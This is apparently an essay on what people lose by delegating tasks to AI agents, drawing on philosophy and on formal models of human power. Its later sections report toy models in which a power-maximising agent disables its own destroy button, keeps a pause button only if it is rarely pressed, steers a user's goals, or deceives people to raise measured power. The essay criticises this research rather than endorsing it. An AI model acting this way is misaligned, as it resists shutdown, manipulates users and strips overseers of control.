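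An opponent of delegation could build on this by arguing that having an end, unlike having a wish, involves commitment to the means. The daughter has left all the means to the agent, so she isn't committed to any particular ones. On this view, she has only a wish, which a machine happens to be fulfilling.

As it stands, the argument fails because instructing an agent is a means. A man who hires a builder has willed his new kitchen, even though he does none of the building himself, and Aristotle's remark about friends supports the same point. If the agent really can do everything else, the daughter only had to give the instruction.

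However, the contrast between willing and wishing helps show what delegation can hide. If the builder walks off the job, the man who wants a kitchen finds another builder. We could ask what the daughter would do if the agent told her that nothing was working. The end was hers all along if she would drive up on Saturday and try something else, but she was only wishing if she would think it a pity and carry on with her week. With a cheap and reliable agent she may never find out which it was, and neither will her father, who might care about the difference more than she does. Effort also forces people to choose, because nobody has time to pursue everything they would like. An agent that works on thirty of her wishes at once spares her from deciding which of them she is serious about.

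### Ends that people grow into

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), considers people who are trying to acquire a value that they don't yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she doesn't love classical music yet. A good grade isn't her whole reason for sitting through a symphony, but she can't yet hear enough of the music's beauty to claim that as her reason. Callard calls someone like this an aspirant and says she acts on a "proleptic reason", one that she knows she understands poorly and hopes to understand better by carrying on.

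An aspirant can't first choose her end and then hand over the means, because she comes to understand the end by practising. Suppose the daughter and her father were never close, and her mother always did the talking. She would like to be someone who enjoys an afternoon with him. Their afternoons are now mostly cricket and long silences, and she looks at the clock. But once he told her about driving across France in 1971, and she forgot the time. She senses that there is more to find in his company, but she could tell an agent little more than that she wants "a better relationship with Dad". If the agent keeps him company in her place, she won't find out what more there is.

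Aspirants rely on other people for a great deal, as Callard's student relies on a teacher to choose the symphonies. The daughter's agent could book her train, remind her about France and find a road map from the period. People can also acquire values without practising them first, as many parents do when an unplanned child arrives. Someone who already knows exactly what she gets from lunch with her father doesn't need more lunches to understand why she wants them.

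So Callard's argument applies to fewer ends than Dewey's does. Where it does apply, it is harder to answer, because no report of the afternoons could do for the daughter what spending them would do. It is also hard to know in advance where it applies. A man who hands over his cooking because he only wants to eat will never discover whether he would have come to love it. (Whether an activity makes someone's life better in its own right is a separate matter.)

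### Depending on whoever supplies the means

G. W. F. Hegel described a master who comes to depend on his slave. In Alexandre Kojève's reading, this dependence is physical as well as psychological, because the slave does all the work. Brian Patrick Green applies this reading to AI in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025). He warns that people who choose only goals and never means will become "enslaved masters", with wants they can't satisfy on their own. He thinks this differs from ordinary delegation, in which a human still knows how to do the job and can explain it.

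The argument is that someone who can't supply the means gets what she wants only while the supplier cooperates. The supplier can refuse, raise the price or offer something slightly different, so her choice of ends has effects only within the limits the supplier allows. People also often stop wanting things they can't get.

After three years, the agent knows the secretary of the bridge club, the neighbour with the spare key and the subjects that upset her father. The daughter knows none of this. The company then removes outings from her subscription and offers video calls with other pensioners instead. She still wants what she wanted before, but she doesn't know where to start, so she accepts the calls. A year later, she thinks of her father's loneliness in terms of whether he is getting his calls. Dewey worried about something similar in *Aims in Education*, where he wrote that when social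 relations are unequal, some people have their aims dictated from outside, and what they call their own aims are really means to other people's ends.

A fair reply is that everybody depends on suppliers. Most people couldn't generate their own electricity, but they don't usually think of themselves as slaves to the power company. Green allows for this by distinguishing dependence on technology from dependence on intelligence, but that does little to answer the objection, because people have long depended on the intelligence of their doctors and lawyers. It matters more whether people can leave a supplier. If the daughter could take the agent's records to a rival company, or manage passably on her own for a month, she could refuse the video calls. The argument is also more about whether she can achieve her ends than whether she can choose them, since even a prisoner can have ends.

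Being able to leave is less useful to someone who can't tell good work from bad. If the daughter no longer knows her father well enough to judge how he is doing, she would have little basis for choosing the next supplier. Experiments can measure how much ability people lose by delegating. But as an argument about ends, the appeal to dependence shows only that the separation of ends from means is insecure, not that it is impossible.

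### Partial plans, employers and patients

One reply to all five arguments is that people routinely settle on ends long before they settle on means. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that plans are typically partial. Suppose a woman decides in March to spend August in Lisbon and leaves the flights until later. She is already committed, because the decision rules out a summer job and means she has to work out how to get to Portugal in time. Bratman thought people have to plan like this because they have limited time to think and can't foresee everything. If she can leave gaps in her plan in March and fill them herself in June, it is hard to see why someone else couldn't fill them.

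In practice, people often choose an end and leave the means to someone else. A patient with a broken hip wants to walk again and has no opinion about which surgical cement to use. The surgeon makes dozens of choices while she is unconscious, and people still regard the end as hers. Employers routinely delegate tasks in the same way.

This defeats the claim that people can never choose ends without choosing the means. But when Bratman's traveller fills the gaps in her own plan, she takes account of everything else she cares about. If the only affordable flight lands at three in the morning, she may decide to go to Wales instead. A delegate can't do that without knowing her other ends. Bratman's later work on acting together describes two people who intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it red all over and the other blue. They share a goal, but their plans for the details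 don't mesh, so they will have to talk.

Surgeons have learned which choices to discuss with patients. They don't ask about stitches, but they should consult a singer with throat cancer before an operation that would take away her voice. This takes skill, because the surgeon has to recognise that a seemingly medical choice is partly about what the patient wants to live for. A delegate without that skill can follow every instruction and still fail to achieve part of the client's end. For example, a restaurant owner who asks a manager to make the place profitable may return six months later to find it profitable but somewhere he would never choose to eat.

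Patients delegate a single operation, and employers delegate work for set hours. An AI agent, by contrast, could fill the gaps in most of a person's plans at once. The closest historical cases to such broad delegation are less encouraging. The later Merovingian kings of the Franks left government to officials called mayors of the palace, and in 751 one of them, Pepin, took the throne.

### Which means people can hand over

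People can usually hand over the means safely when the end is what Aristotle called a product apart from the activity, they would recognise success, and the possible routes differ only in ways they already know how to rank, such as price or speed. The daughter can let her agent compare coach fares, find out when the bridge club meets, apply for her father's bus pass and move a call when a meeting overruns. If it does these things badly, she loses some time or money, but she still wants the same thing for him. She should keep copies of the contacts and records so that she can change agents.

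The daughter can't hand over other means without changing the end, such as the calls and visits by which she keeps her father company and the afternoons through which she is getting to know him. She also can't hand over the decision about what "less lonely" should mean for him and still claim to have set the end herself. She can ask for advice about it, most obviously from him.

Many tasks fall in between, such as drafting messages, shortlisting clubs and keeping track of how he is. Handing these over does little harm to her end if the agent brings the doubtful choices back to her while they are still open. It should also show her some options it would have rejected and some drawbacks she didn't ask about. This would take her perhaps an hour a month, and the agent would have to be good at telling which choices are doubtful.

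This sorting depends on what the particular person wants, so a list of tasks isn't enough to do it. Booking a train is a chore for most people, but if the daughter and her father have always planned their journeys together, then booking the train belongs with the visits.

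## Philosophical arguments: what flourishing requires people to do themselves

A retired postman wants the river through his town to be clean enough to swim in, as it was when he was a boy. The end is his own, and he doesn't mind whether it is achieved through a lawsuit, a new sewage works or a change in where the farmers keep their cattle. So he can hand the whole job to an AI agent without changing what he wants. Suppose he does, and three years later children are swimming there. He has what he wanted, but the question is whether he has missed anything by having almost no part in it.

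Philosophers who think people need to do some things themselves usually appeal to flourishing, which means living well as a whole. On their accounts, flourishing depends on what a person does and becomes, as well as on what they get or feel.

### Effective power and control

Amartya Sen's work suggests that the postman may have missed very little. In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen (1985) distinguished control from effective power. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, explains that people have control when they make the choices and carry out the procedures themselves, whether or not they succeed. They have effective power when things go a certain way because they would have chosen it, even if others do all the work. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, repeats two of Sen's examples. Police who keep muggers off the streets serve the liberty of a pedestrian who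 never gave them an order. Doctors serve an unconscious patient's liberty when they withhold a treatment she wouldn't have wanted, even if they think she needs it.

Getting what one wants by luck doesn't count as agency. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, imagines that Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey bakes one by mistake after using the wrong mix. Alex gets the cake but has no effective power over getting it. Pettit adds that a person's preference must decide the outcome whatever that preference is, and without depending on somebody's favour. He describes an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to give his poor subjects food, teachers and flights to foreign hospitals. They live well, but he could stop whenever he liked, so Pettit denies that they are free in the way that matters. If the AI agent's maker can withdraw it at will, the postman is in a milder version of the subjects'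 position.

More control isn't always better. When Keleher posts a letter, she doesn't want to decide whether a truck or a van collects it, or when. She credits Sen with recognizing that such choices would add nothing to her agency.

Keleher finds a second distinction in Sen's later *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). A person has "realised agency success" when her objectives come about, whatever part she played, and "instrumental agency success" when they come about partly through her own efforts. Someone might want peace in two countries but work for it in only one. If both wars end, she has realised success twice and instrumental success once. Keleher objects that the peace she didn't work for isn't a success of her agency at all, since it reflects no power of hers. The postman, by contrast, did play a very small part in the result, because the agent acted on the postman's instruction.

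None of this shows that the postman is worse off. Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. Alkire gives the example of a volunteer who works late at a homeless shelter and goes home tired and anxious. She has advanced her goals but somewhat reduced her well-being. The postman could be her opposite, with less agency but a good life. To show that he has missed something, we need a reason to think that bringing things about is part of living well.

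### Nozick's result machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked whether people would float in a tank for life while electrodes gave them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought they would refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone in a tank is no particular sort of person.

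Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. For those who also wanted to make a difference in the world, a result machine would produce any result they would have produced and add their contribution to any joint effort. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine* combines all three machines in one example. Someone uses the transformation machine to become a brilliant doctor, cures the common cold with the result machine, and then uses the experience machine to enjoy the experience of having discovered the cure. Is that worth as much as training as a doctor and finding the cure? Nozick suspected that the machines would be living people's lives for them, and that people want to live, "an active verb", in contact with reality.

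The result machine is the most relevant of the three to delegation because it deceives nobody. A person could refuse the tank simply because the novel wouldn't exist. But the postman's river really is clean, and he knows how it got that way. If he still lacks something, it is probably having cleaned the river himself.

Nozick wrote only a few lines about the result machine, though. The machine produces what the person would have produced, whereas an AI agent may achieve far more. Working alone, the postman might have persuaded one farmer to fence off a stream. His choice was between a small result that was mostly his and a large one that mostly wasn't, and Nozick's example doesn't test which result people would prefer.

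Another doubt is that people may refuse such machines only because the machines are unfamiliar. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* describes a reversed case by the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi, in which a credible source tells you that you are already in an experience machine, and you have no idea what reality is like. Anyone who would hesitate to leave might just prefer what they are used to.

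To reverse the result machine in the same way, suppose the postman had campaigned for ten years and then learned that a hidden machine had produced all the results he thought were his own. A preference for the familiar would favour leaving it on, but I suspect many people in his place would want it off for the next campaign. A father who learned the same thing about nursing his daughter through an illness would probably want it left on. So a preference for the familiar doesn't fully explain these reactions, but how much people mind the machine seems to depend heavily on what is at stake.

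### Frankfurt on the use of having ends

Nozick didn't explain why doing things should matter so much, but Harry Frankfurt offers an explanation. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009) starts with the familiar view that a means gets its value from the end it leads to. On that view, effort is a burden, and anyone who can have the end without it should do so.

Frankfurt argued that this leaves out why people need final ends. Someone who wanted nothing for its own sake would have nothing worth doing. He might keep busy, but without purpose, and he would be bored. Frankfurt saw boredom as a dulling of the mind that people have a deep need to avoid. So final ends are themselves useful, because they give people worthwhile activity. That activity is valuable beyond what it produces, because a life without worthwhile activity would be empty.

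If this is right, people choosing what to care about should consider more than how good each end would be once achieved. The postman could have taken up the cause of a new bench for the high street, which he could have got by ringing the council. Even if the town would have enjoyed the bench as much as the river, the river was a better end for him, because pursuing it in the old way would have filled his years with water samples, meetings and arguments with farmers.

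The postman may have taken up the river because retirement left his weeks empty, and may now love it for itself. If he cared about clean water only to keep himself occupied, he wouldn't really care about it, and the water samples would lose their point. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) addresses this problem by separating a person's reasons for choosing an end from their reasons for pursuing it. As a teenager, Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do something, and she settles on surgery. Schmidtz calls her original goal a "maieutic" end, one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Once she has chosen surgery, she can pursue it for its own sake, as the postman can with the river.

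But if he loves it for itself, he has every reason to use whatever cleans it fastest. The activity was worthwhile because the end mattered, and for the same reason he should let the agent take it over. People rarely faced this conflict when nobody else was going to do the work. Frankfurt's argument suggests that the postman will need another end that takes some effort, not that he should keep doing this work himself. Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if such ends ran out.

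### What each account would leave to AI

Aristotle held that flourishing is activity, so having good qualities isn't enough if a person doesn't use them. He pointed out that the crowns at the Olympic games go to people who compete, even if there are stronger people in the stands. Ober and Tasioulas (2024) apply this idea to AI in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*. They think that human fulfilment depends on exercising the capacities for reason, social life and communication, and they include reasoning about means as well as ends. People who chose only their ends and left the means to AI would therefore give up a good part of what makes their lives go well.

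Ober and Tasioulas want AI systems to be "intelligent tools" that augment valuable human work without systematically replacing it. It is often hard to tell whether a tool augments or replaces such work. When an agent reads nine years of discharge records for a campaigner, it augments their work if they want to argue at the public hearing, but replaces work they valued if they enjoyed hunting through the records.

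Perfectionists hold that a good life develops human capacities to a high degree. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka counts physical, theoretical and practical capacities. People exercise their practical capacities well when they achieve far-reaching ends that organise many smaller ends, and when they succeed through well-founded beliefs rather than luck. AI could help a good deal with this. If agents took the samples and wrote the letters, the postman could plan for the whole river valley, coordinating twenty farms over ten years. But if he only types "clean up the river", the agent does the organising. By Hurka's standard, he can hand over the steps much more readily than the plan.

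In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney raise a similar worry, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people acting intentionally know what they are doing and why without having to observe themselves. A man sketching a robot can explain his pencil strokes. If an AI tool draws the robot's arm and someone asks him about the shading, he can say only that the AI did it that way. Zhang and Varshney say that a sailor hauling a rope may not know the ship's whole plan, but he can defer to a captain who does. They argue that people can't defer to AI in this way because it isn't conscious and can't share their purpose.

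That last step is doubtful. If the agent truthfully explains why it approached the dairy farm first, the postman can understand the reason and argue with it, whether or not the agent is conscious. But he would still know the campaign mostly from reading reports.

Avigail Ferdman focuses on people's surroundings rather than on the people themselves. In *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* (2023), she considers whether technologies give people good opportunities to know, create, be sociable, use their bodies and exercise their will. She has since argued that the loss of skill through AI is a structural problem, which people can't solve just by deciding to practise. Even if the postman insists on speaking at the hearing himself, there may be nobody there for him to persuade if the water company, the farmers and the regulator have all sent AI agents.

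The capability approach, which Sen pioneered and Martha Nussbaum developed, is much more permissive. It judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, and they needn't use every ability. In Sen's example, someone who fasts eats as little as someone who starves, but could choose to eat. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" ideal on which people live well only by active effort. Sen replied that he had not meant this, and Pettit defends him by arguing that freedom requires people's preferences to be decisive, and that others can arrange this for them.

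So the postman could leave the river to the agent for good, provided he could take it back. Alkire reports a survey question that would suit his case. After people say that somebody else makes a certain decision, the interviewer asks whether they could make it themselves if they wished. The postman's answer may change over time, since after five years without looking at a discharge record he may no longer be able to read one. The range of options matters too. Pettit explains that Sen rejects the standard economic view, noted in Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987), that a consumer loses nothing if every option except the best one disappears. On Sen's view, the postman would still lose something if an agent picked the right plan and let all the others lapse.

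Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces a result, and that a process is difficult because of the effort it takes. The result needn't be valuable in itself. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm warn in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that as machines supply more of the skill and effort, there will be good results that no person can claim as an achievement. But directing others can also be an achievement, as it is for a film director who never touches the camera. Whether directing AI agents is an achievement depends on how hard it is to do well, and directing them will presumably get easier as they improve.

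Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) describes "practices", which are established cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming, architecture and sustaining a family. MacIntyre imagines bribing a clever child with sweets to play chess. The child could get sweets in other ways, and has every reason to cheat if cheating works. In time the child may come to care about goods internal to chess, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and imagination, which people can get only by playing chess or something like it. An AI agent can't provide these goods by acting for someone, even if it can provide external rewards like sweets.

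The strictest view is a religious one, from the Octet Collaborative's *Agency, Vocation, and AI*. The paper defines power as the capacity to bring about what one wants, and concedes that if only power mattered, it would be hard to see why people shouldn't delegate everything to AI. But it defines agency as the freedom to do what God made people to do, with limited abilities and for ends they didn't invent, and concludes that people cannot exercise agency by delegation. A man who answered his calling and failed would still have exercised agency, but he would not have done so if an AI agent had succeeded for him.

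This argument will persuade only readers who accept that people have such a calling. Even they must allow some delegation, since a nurse with a vocation can let someone else do her tax return. According to the essay itself, people should decide what not to delegate, which implies that they may delegate other things.

Applied to the river, the accounts might divide the work as follows.

| Account | What the postman could leave to an agent | What he would do himself |
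|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian activity | Searching records and filling in forms | Deliberate with his neighbours and speak at the hearing |
| Hurka's perfectionism | Carrying out the steps | Make the plan, and know why it should work |
| Capability approach | All of it | Only what keeps him able to take it back |
| Achievement | Work that takes him little effort or skill | A difficult share of the work that affects the result |
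| Practices | Whatever brings only money, standing or clean water | Take part in activities with goods of their own, such as local politics |
| Religious vocation | Errands that are no part of his calling | Whatever he is called to do, even if he does it worse |

Most of these accounts don't require him to work on this particular river. By Hurka's standard, he could flourish as a choirmaster and let an agent do everything in the middle and right-hand columns. Only the account of vocation might require him to do a particular job.

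### The case that he has lost nothing

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, will see nothing to regret if the postman enjoys his morning swim and isn't bored. A desire theorist, who thinks that people's lives go well when they get what they want, will say that the postman has what he wanted if he wanted the river to be clean, but not if he wanted to clean it himself.

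The desire theory explains why people recoil from Nozick's machines, since most people want to act for themselves, without implying that a contented man's life is missing something. Nozick resisted this answer in his later discussion of the experience machine, published in 1989. He said that connection with reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters. *Experience Machine* (2016), an article in *Philosophy Compass*, reads him as reporting two separate things he thought reflection on the case reveals: that hedonism and desire theories are false, and that well-being includes something like connecting with reality. On that reading, Nozick offers little further argument to someone who reflects on the case and sees neither.

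The postman's grandson is a harder case for desire theorists. He grew up with AI agents, has never tried to bring about anything difficult and has no wish to, yet he gets everything he wants. Pettit raises a similar problem about freedom, since a prisoner doesn't become free by coming to prefer being in prison. A desire theorist can reasonably reply that what counts is what the grandson would want if he knew both kinds of life well. But he might have to try the kind of life he has been avoiding to find that out.

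Even if Cohen's complaint doesn't apply to Sen, it has force against everyone who makes activity central to well-being. He thought that such a view "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". What the children in the river got was purely a gift. People are also glad of sunshine, inheritances and friends who cook for them, and they don't think less of a good dinner because they didn't help make it.

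Delegating to an agent also saves time. Sen quotes Karl Marx's hope for a society in which a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner. The postman could spend the three years he saved learning to sing or teaching his granddaughter to swim. Perfectionists should welcome this if the new activities use his capacities more than writing to the water company did. They object to people delegating one thing after another and never taking up anything in its place, but how many would do that is an empirical question.

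Other people's interests limit all these accounts. If the agent needs three years and the postman would have needed twenty, doing the job himself would have made the town's children wait seventeen more summers, and his flourishing is a poor excuse for that. So even someone who is sure that he missed something by handing the job over can think he was right to do it.

### Whether chosen difficulty can replace needed effort

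If AI does the work that needs doing, people can still choose to do difficult things. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules against carrying it there by hand because those rules make golf possible.

C. Thi Nguyen's work on value capture concerns scores that take over people's values, but he is more hopeful about scores in games. His *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) describes "striving play", in which someone takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. A striving player chooses an end for the sake of the means, which reverses the usual order in ordinary life. She has to try to win during the game, or there is no struggle, but she can drop the goal afterward. In the party game Twister, the best moment is usually when everyone falls over,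 which is funny only because they were trying not to.

Schmidtz quotes the Aristotle scholar Sarah Broadie's remark that people set up all sorts of trivial ends for the satisfaction of achieving them correctly. He thinks most people simply find themselves wanting to be competent, as self-determination theory in psychology also suggests. People kept playing chess after computers overtook the best human players in the 1990s.

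Games also satisfy several of the accounts. MacIntyre uses chess as an example of a practice, and under Bradford's definition a difficult win can count as an achievement even if nothing else depends on it. A golfer who has spent thirty years on her swing has exercised her body and her will. If flourishing required only skilled and difficult activity, people could have as much of it as they wanted by choosing difficult things to do.

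Hurka admires games but thinks they fall short of the best activities. In *Games and the Good* (2006), he argues that excellence in a game deserves less admiration than success in something equally hard that does a great deal of good. Workplace Insight's *A philosophical take on meaningful work* makes the related claim that a meaningful job must contribute something useful to other people.

An imaginary volunteer mountain rescue team can show what being needed adds. In its valley, drones now find every lost walker and carry them down. The team's members still climb in bad weather, practise with ropes and go to the pub afterwards, so they have kept their skills, their fitness and one another. They are glad that nobody dies on the mountain any more. But nobody is waiting for them, and if they stay at home on a wet night, the only consequence is a cancelled practice. I think they have lost something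 real, though it would be monstrous to ground the drones to restore it.

Suits had a similar doubt. In his utopia machines provide everything, so a man who likes building houses and another who likes scientific research can do these things only as games. At the end of the book, his Grasshopper predicts that such people would decide a life of games was hardly worth living. They would then begin to persuade themselves that houses built by people were better than those made by computers.

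The Grasshopper may be too pessimistic, because games create needs. A football team needs its goalkeeper on Saturday, and a choir with two basses needs both. These needs are real even though the activities are optional, and a machine can't meet them if the point is to play or sing together. But they are small, and a goalkeeper who wants to matter to somebody may reasonably want to matter outside the game too.

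People also need some things that only a particular person can give them. The rescue team became unnecessary because a lost walker needs to get down and doesn't care who carries him. But if a widowed father wants his daughter's company, only she can give him that, however good the agent she uses to make him less lonely becomes. She doesn't have to invent an obstacle to make her visits matter.

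## Formal models of human power over outcomes

On the capability approach, the postman can leave his river to an AI agent as long as he could take the job back. What the daughter gives up by delegating also depends partly on what she could still achieve for her father if she tried. Some AI researchers represent what a person could achieve as a number that a machine might track or try to raise. They fully describe a small artificial world, including everything each person and machine in it can do, and then prove or simulate what would happen if a machine acted on that number. This work can reveal unintended consequences, but it can't establish that real people resemble the ones in the model.

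### Why leave out what people want?

A more obvious plan is for the machine to work out what someone wants and help her get it. The assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described in 2016, formalizes Russell's idea that machines should be uncertain about people's objectives. The person has a fixed reward function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for her. The machine must maximize her score while learning the function from her behavior. If the daughter turns down three bridge clubs, the machine should become less confident that she wants to play cards.

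Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this works only if a true reward function exists and behaviour can reveal it. People's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. A daughter who stops visiting on Sundays may care less about her father or may be exhausted. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, add that machines often infer the wrong reward function, and that pursuing even a slightly wrong one can be unsafe.

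A machine could instead make sure that the daughter can achieve a wide range of things, without guessing which of them she wants. Whatever she turns out to want will probably be among them.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed the best-known measure of this sort in 2005 and called it empowerment. It combines how much someone can influence their surroundings with how much of that influence they can perceive, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains. The mathematics comes from communications engineering, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a noisy line can carry. In Klyubin's measure, the "line" runs from a person's actions to the later state of the world:

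$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} \mathrm{MI}(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the person's next few actions, and *S′* is the state that follows them. MI is mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the actions by seeing the later state. The formula uses the mix of actions that maximizes this number. Someone with eight buttons, each lighting a different lamp, has three bits of empowerment because 2³ = 8. If all eight buttons light the same lamp, she has none. Yang and colleagues describe two people in separate locked rooms. The one with a key has more empowerment because she can also reach everything outside.

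Researchers have built assistants that try to raise an approximation of this number for a simulated user, and a training method called Empower applies the idea to language models. The formula is attractive because it contains no goals for the machine to get wrong. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a board of switches to show that the absence of goals is also the formula's main weakness.

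In their example, a person has three moves and might hold any of four goals. A robot can set up her controls in two ways. In the first, she can reach whichever goal she likes, but her seven switches don't work. She can reach one of the four goals at one of three moments, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. In the second, she can't reach any of the goals, but she can flip one switch or none at each move. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the working switches, even though none of them does anything she could want. An app that offered the daughter hundreds of combinations of colours and ringtones, but couldn't book anything for her father, would have the same fault.

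### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham reintroduce goals without trying to identify which one a person has. In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world in which some condition holds, such as the father having company on Tuesday. For each possible goal, the machine calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if she were pursuing it. This is her capability for that goal, *C*. It equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 in a final state where the goal does not hold. In every other state, *C* is the average of its values in the possible next states, multiplied by a discount for delay. The machine can therefore calculate *C* by working backwards from the final states.

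This calculation needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including their habits and mistakes. It also needs the machine's own behaviour, which can respond to what the person does but can't depend on secretly knowing her goal. Her individual power *I* then combines all the capabilities:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability counts. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. For example, relabelling the goals or adding an impossible one should not change the measured power. The conditions require ζ to be greater than 1, and they recommend 2.

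Suppose that, without her agent, the daughter can be certain of arranging either of two things for her father, a Sunday visit or lunch with a neighbour. Ignoring the discount for delay, her power is log₂(1² + 1²) = log₂ 2, which is 1 bit. With the agent, she could arrange any of eight things, each with a probability of 0.9, so her power is log₂(8 × 0.9²) = log₂ 6.48, or about 2.7 bits. If all eight were certain, her power would be 3 bits, so the unreliability reduces her power by about 0.3 bits.

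Squaring the probabilities matters more when they are lower. An earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses have four possible outcomes in total, and the person can reach each with probability one half. Without squaring, both choices would be worth 1 bit. With squaring, the choice between coin tosses is worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. That seems right, because the person can choose which coin to toss but not how it lands.

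The measure also leads to more sensible behaviour than empowerment does in a few toy cases. A machine that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's machine stops adding options when a longer menu would cause too many mistakes. For one moderately error-prone chooser in their model, that limit is about six options. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the machine asks her to confirm once before it acts. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing with real people.

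### What the number leaves out

The daughter's power rose from 1 bit to 2.7 bits because of what the agent can do. She might have only typed a request, without learning anything. The measure is therefore close to what Sen calls effective power, and it can rise even as she becomes less involved in her father's life.

Designers could partly correct this through the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a goal can concern how something came about, if the model records the past. The list could then include "I visited Dad myself", and an agent that crowded out her visits would lower her capability for that goal. But it would be one goal among many. Suppose the list has forty different coach trips, each certain to be achievable, and one goal of her father having someone to talk to about her mother. With all forty-one available, her power is log₂ 41, or 5.36 bits. If the goal for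 her father becomes impossible, her power falls to 5.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure by splitting some goals more finely than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely the model divides up the world.

The model can also miss dependence on the agent. If it assumes that the agent will always be there, it still rates the daughter's power as high after she has lost touch with the bridge club and the neighbour. Heitzig and Potham propose including a small chance, at every step, that the agent breaks down or turns against people. The agent would then have a reason to keep her capable of managing without it. This is a sensible correction, but how much it protects her depends on how likely the designers assume a failure to be.

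More troublingly, the machine might disable its own off switch. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person could have a button that pauses the machine and another that destroys it. Each working button adds a bit to her power, but she also has more power while the machine is running. The machine will usually disable the destroy button, because pressing it would end the machine's help for good. It will usually leave the pause button working unless she seems too likely to press it. When she had 100 bits of power with the machine's help and 90 without, the machine left the pause button working only if her chance of pressing it at each step was below about one in eleven.

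Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power overall. That is hard to accept if the aim is to keep people in charge. A daughter who can't dismiss her agent, because it has calculated that she can do more with it than without it, has lost something that more power elsewhere doesn't replace. The best answer may well be for designers to require that the off switch work, but then the measure of power isn't enough on its own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, don't claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective by itself.

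### Ignoring which goals people adopt

Suppose the agent praises the bridge club in every message until the daughter no longer considers anything else. Her power is still 2.7 bits, because all eight of her options are as attainable as before. The formula is based on what would happen if she pursued each goal, so how she came to favour one of them doesn't affect the result.

An advantage of this is that Heitzig and Potham's machine gains nothing from changing a person's mind about which goal to pursue, whereas a machine scored on satisfying people's actual wants could do better by giving them wants that are easier to satisfy. But their machine loses nothing by it either, so the measure wouldn't discourage steering that happened as a side effect or because a bridge club had paid for it. Heitzig and Potham also admit that their machine might deceive people about one another, and they suggest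 adding a penalty for this. For example, if the daughter and her uncle would each help only if the other did, the machine could raise their power by giving both of them false expectations.

Their reason for ignoring actual goals is that nobody can identify them reliably. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on one guess about what the daughter wants, but a weaker reason to give no extra weight to something she has mentioned every week for a year. If she has told the agent that her father needs to talk about her mother, it would be odd to treat that as no more important than the thirty-ninth coach trip.

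Heitzig and Potham see the appeal of a compromise in which the agent gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. However, this could bring back the incentive to steer people's goals. Suppose the agent is sure that the daughter wants her father to have someone to talk to, and there is a 0.3 chance of arranging it. That goal contributes 0.3², or 0.09. If the agent talks her into wanting the bridge club, which it can arrange with a probability of 0.9, the contribution rises to 0.81, and her measured power increases by about 3.2 bits. Designers could prevent this by fixing the weights at the start, but then the weights would also stay the same when she changed her mind for good reasons. The agent would need a test of which changes are her own, and the philosophers disagree about that test.

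The same difficulty affects attempts to measure power in a system that people already use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often those goals would have come about by chance. The method is practical and needs only two statistics from the system's logs. But somebody has to record what each person was pursuing, and if they do so after months of steering, the bridge club would count as a success.

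### When helping one person disempowers another

So far, the example has treated the daughter's father only as something for her to arrange. Yang and colleagues studied what happens to people in his position when an AI assistant is trained to increase someone else's power. They built small grid worlds containing a simulated user, bystander and assistant. In the main set-up, the user and the bystander each earn a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so neither has to lose for the other to win. The assistant knows neither one's goal, and the researchers trained it by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

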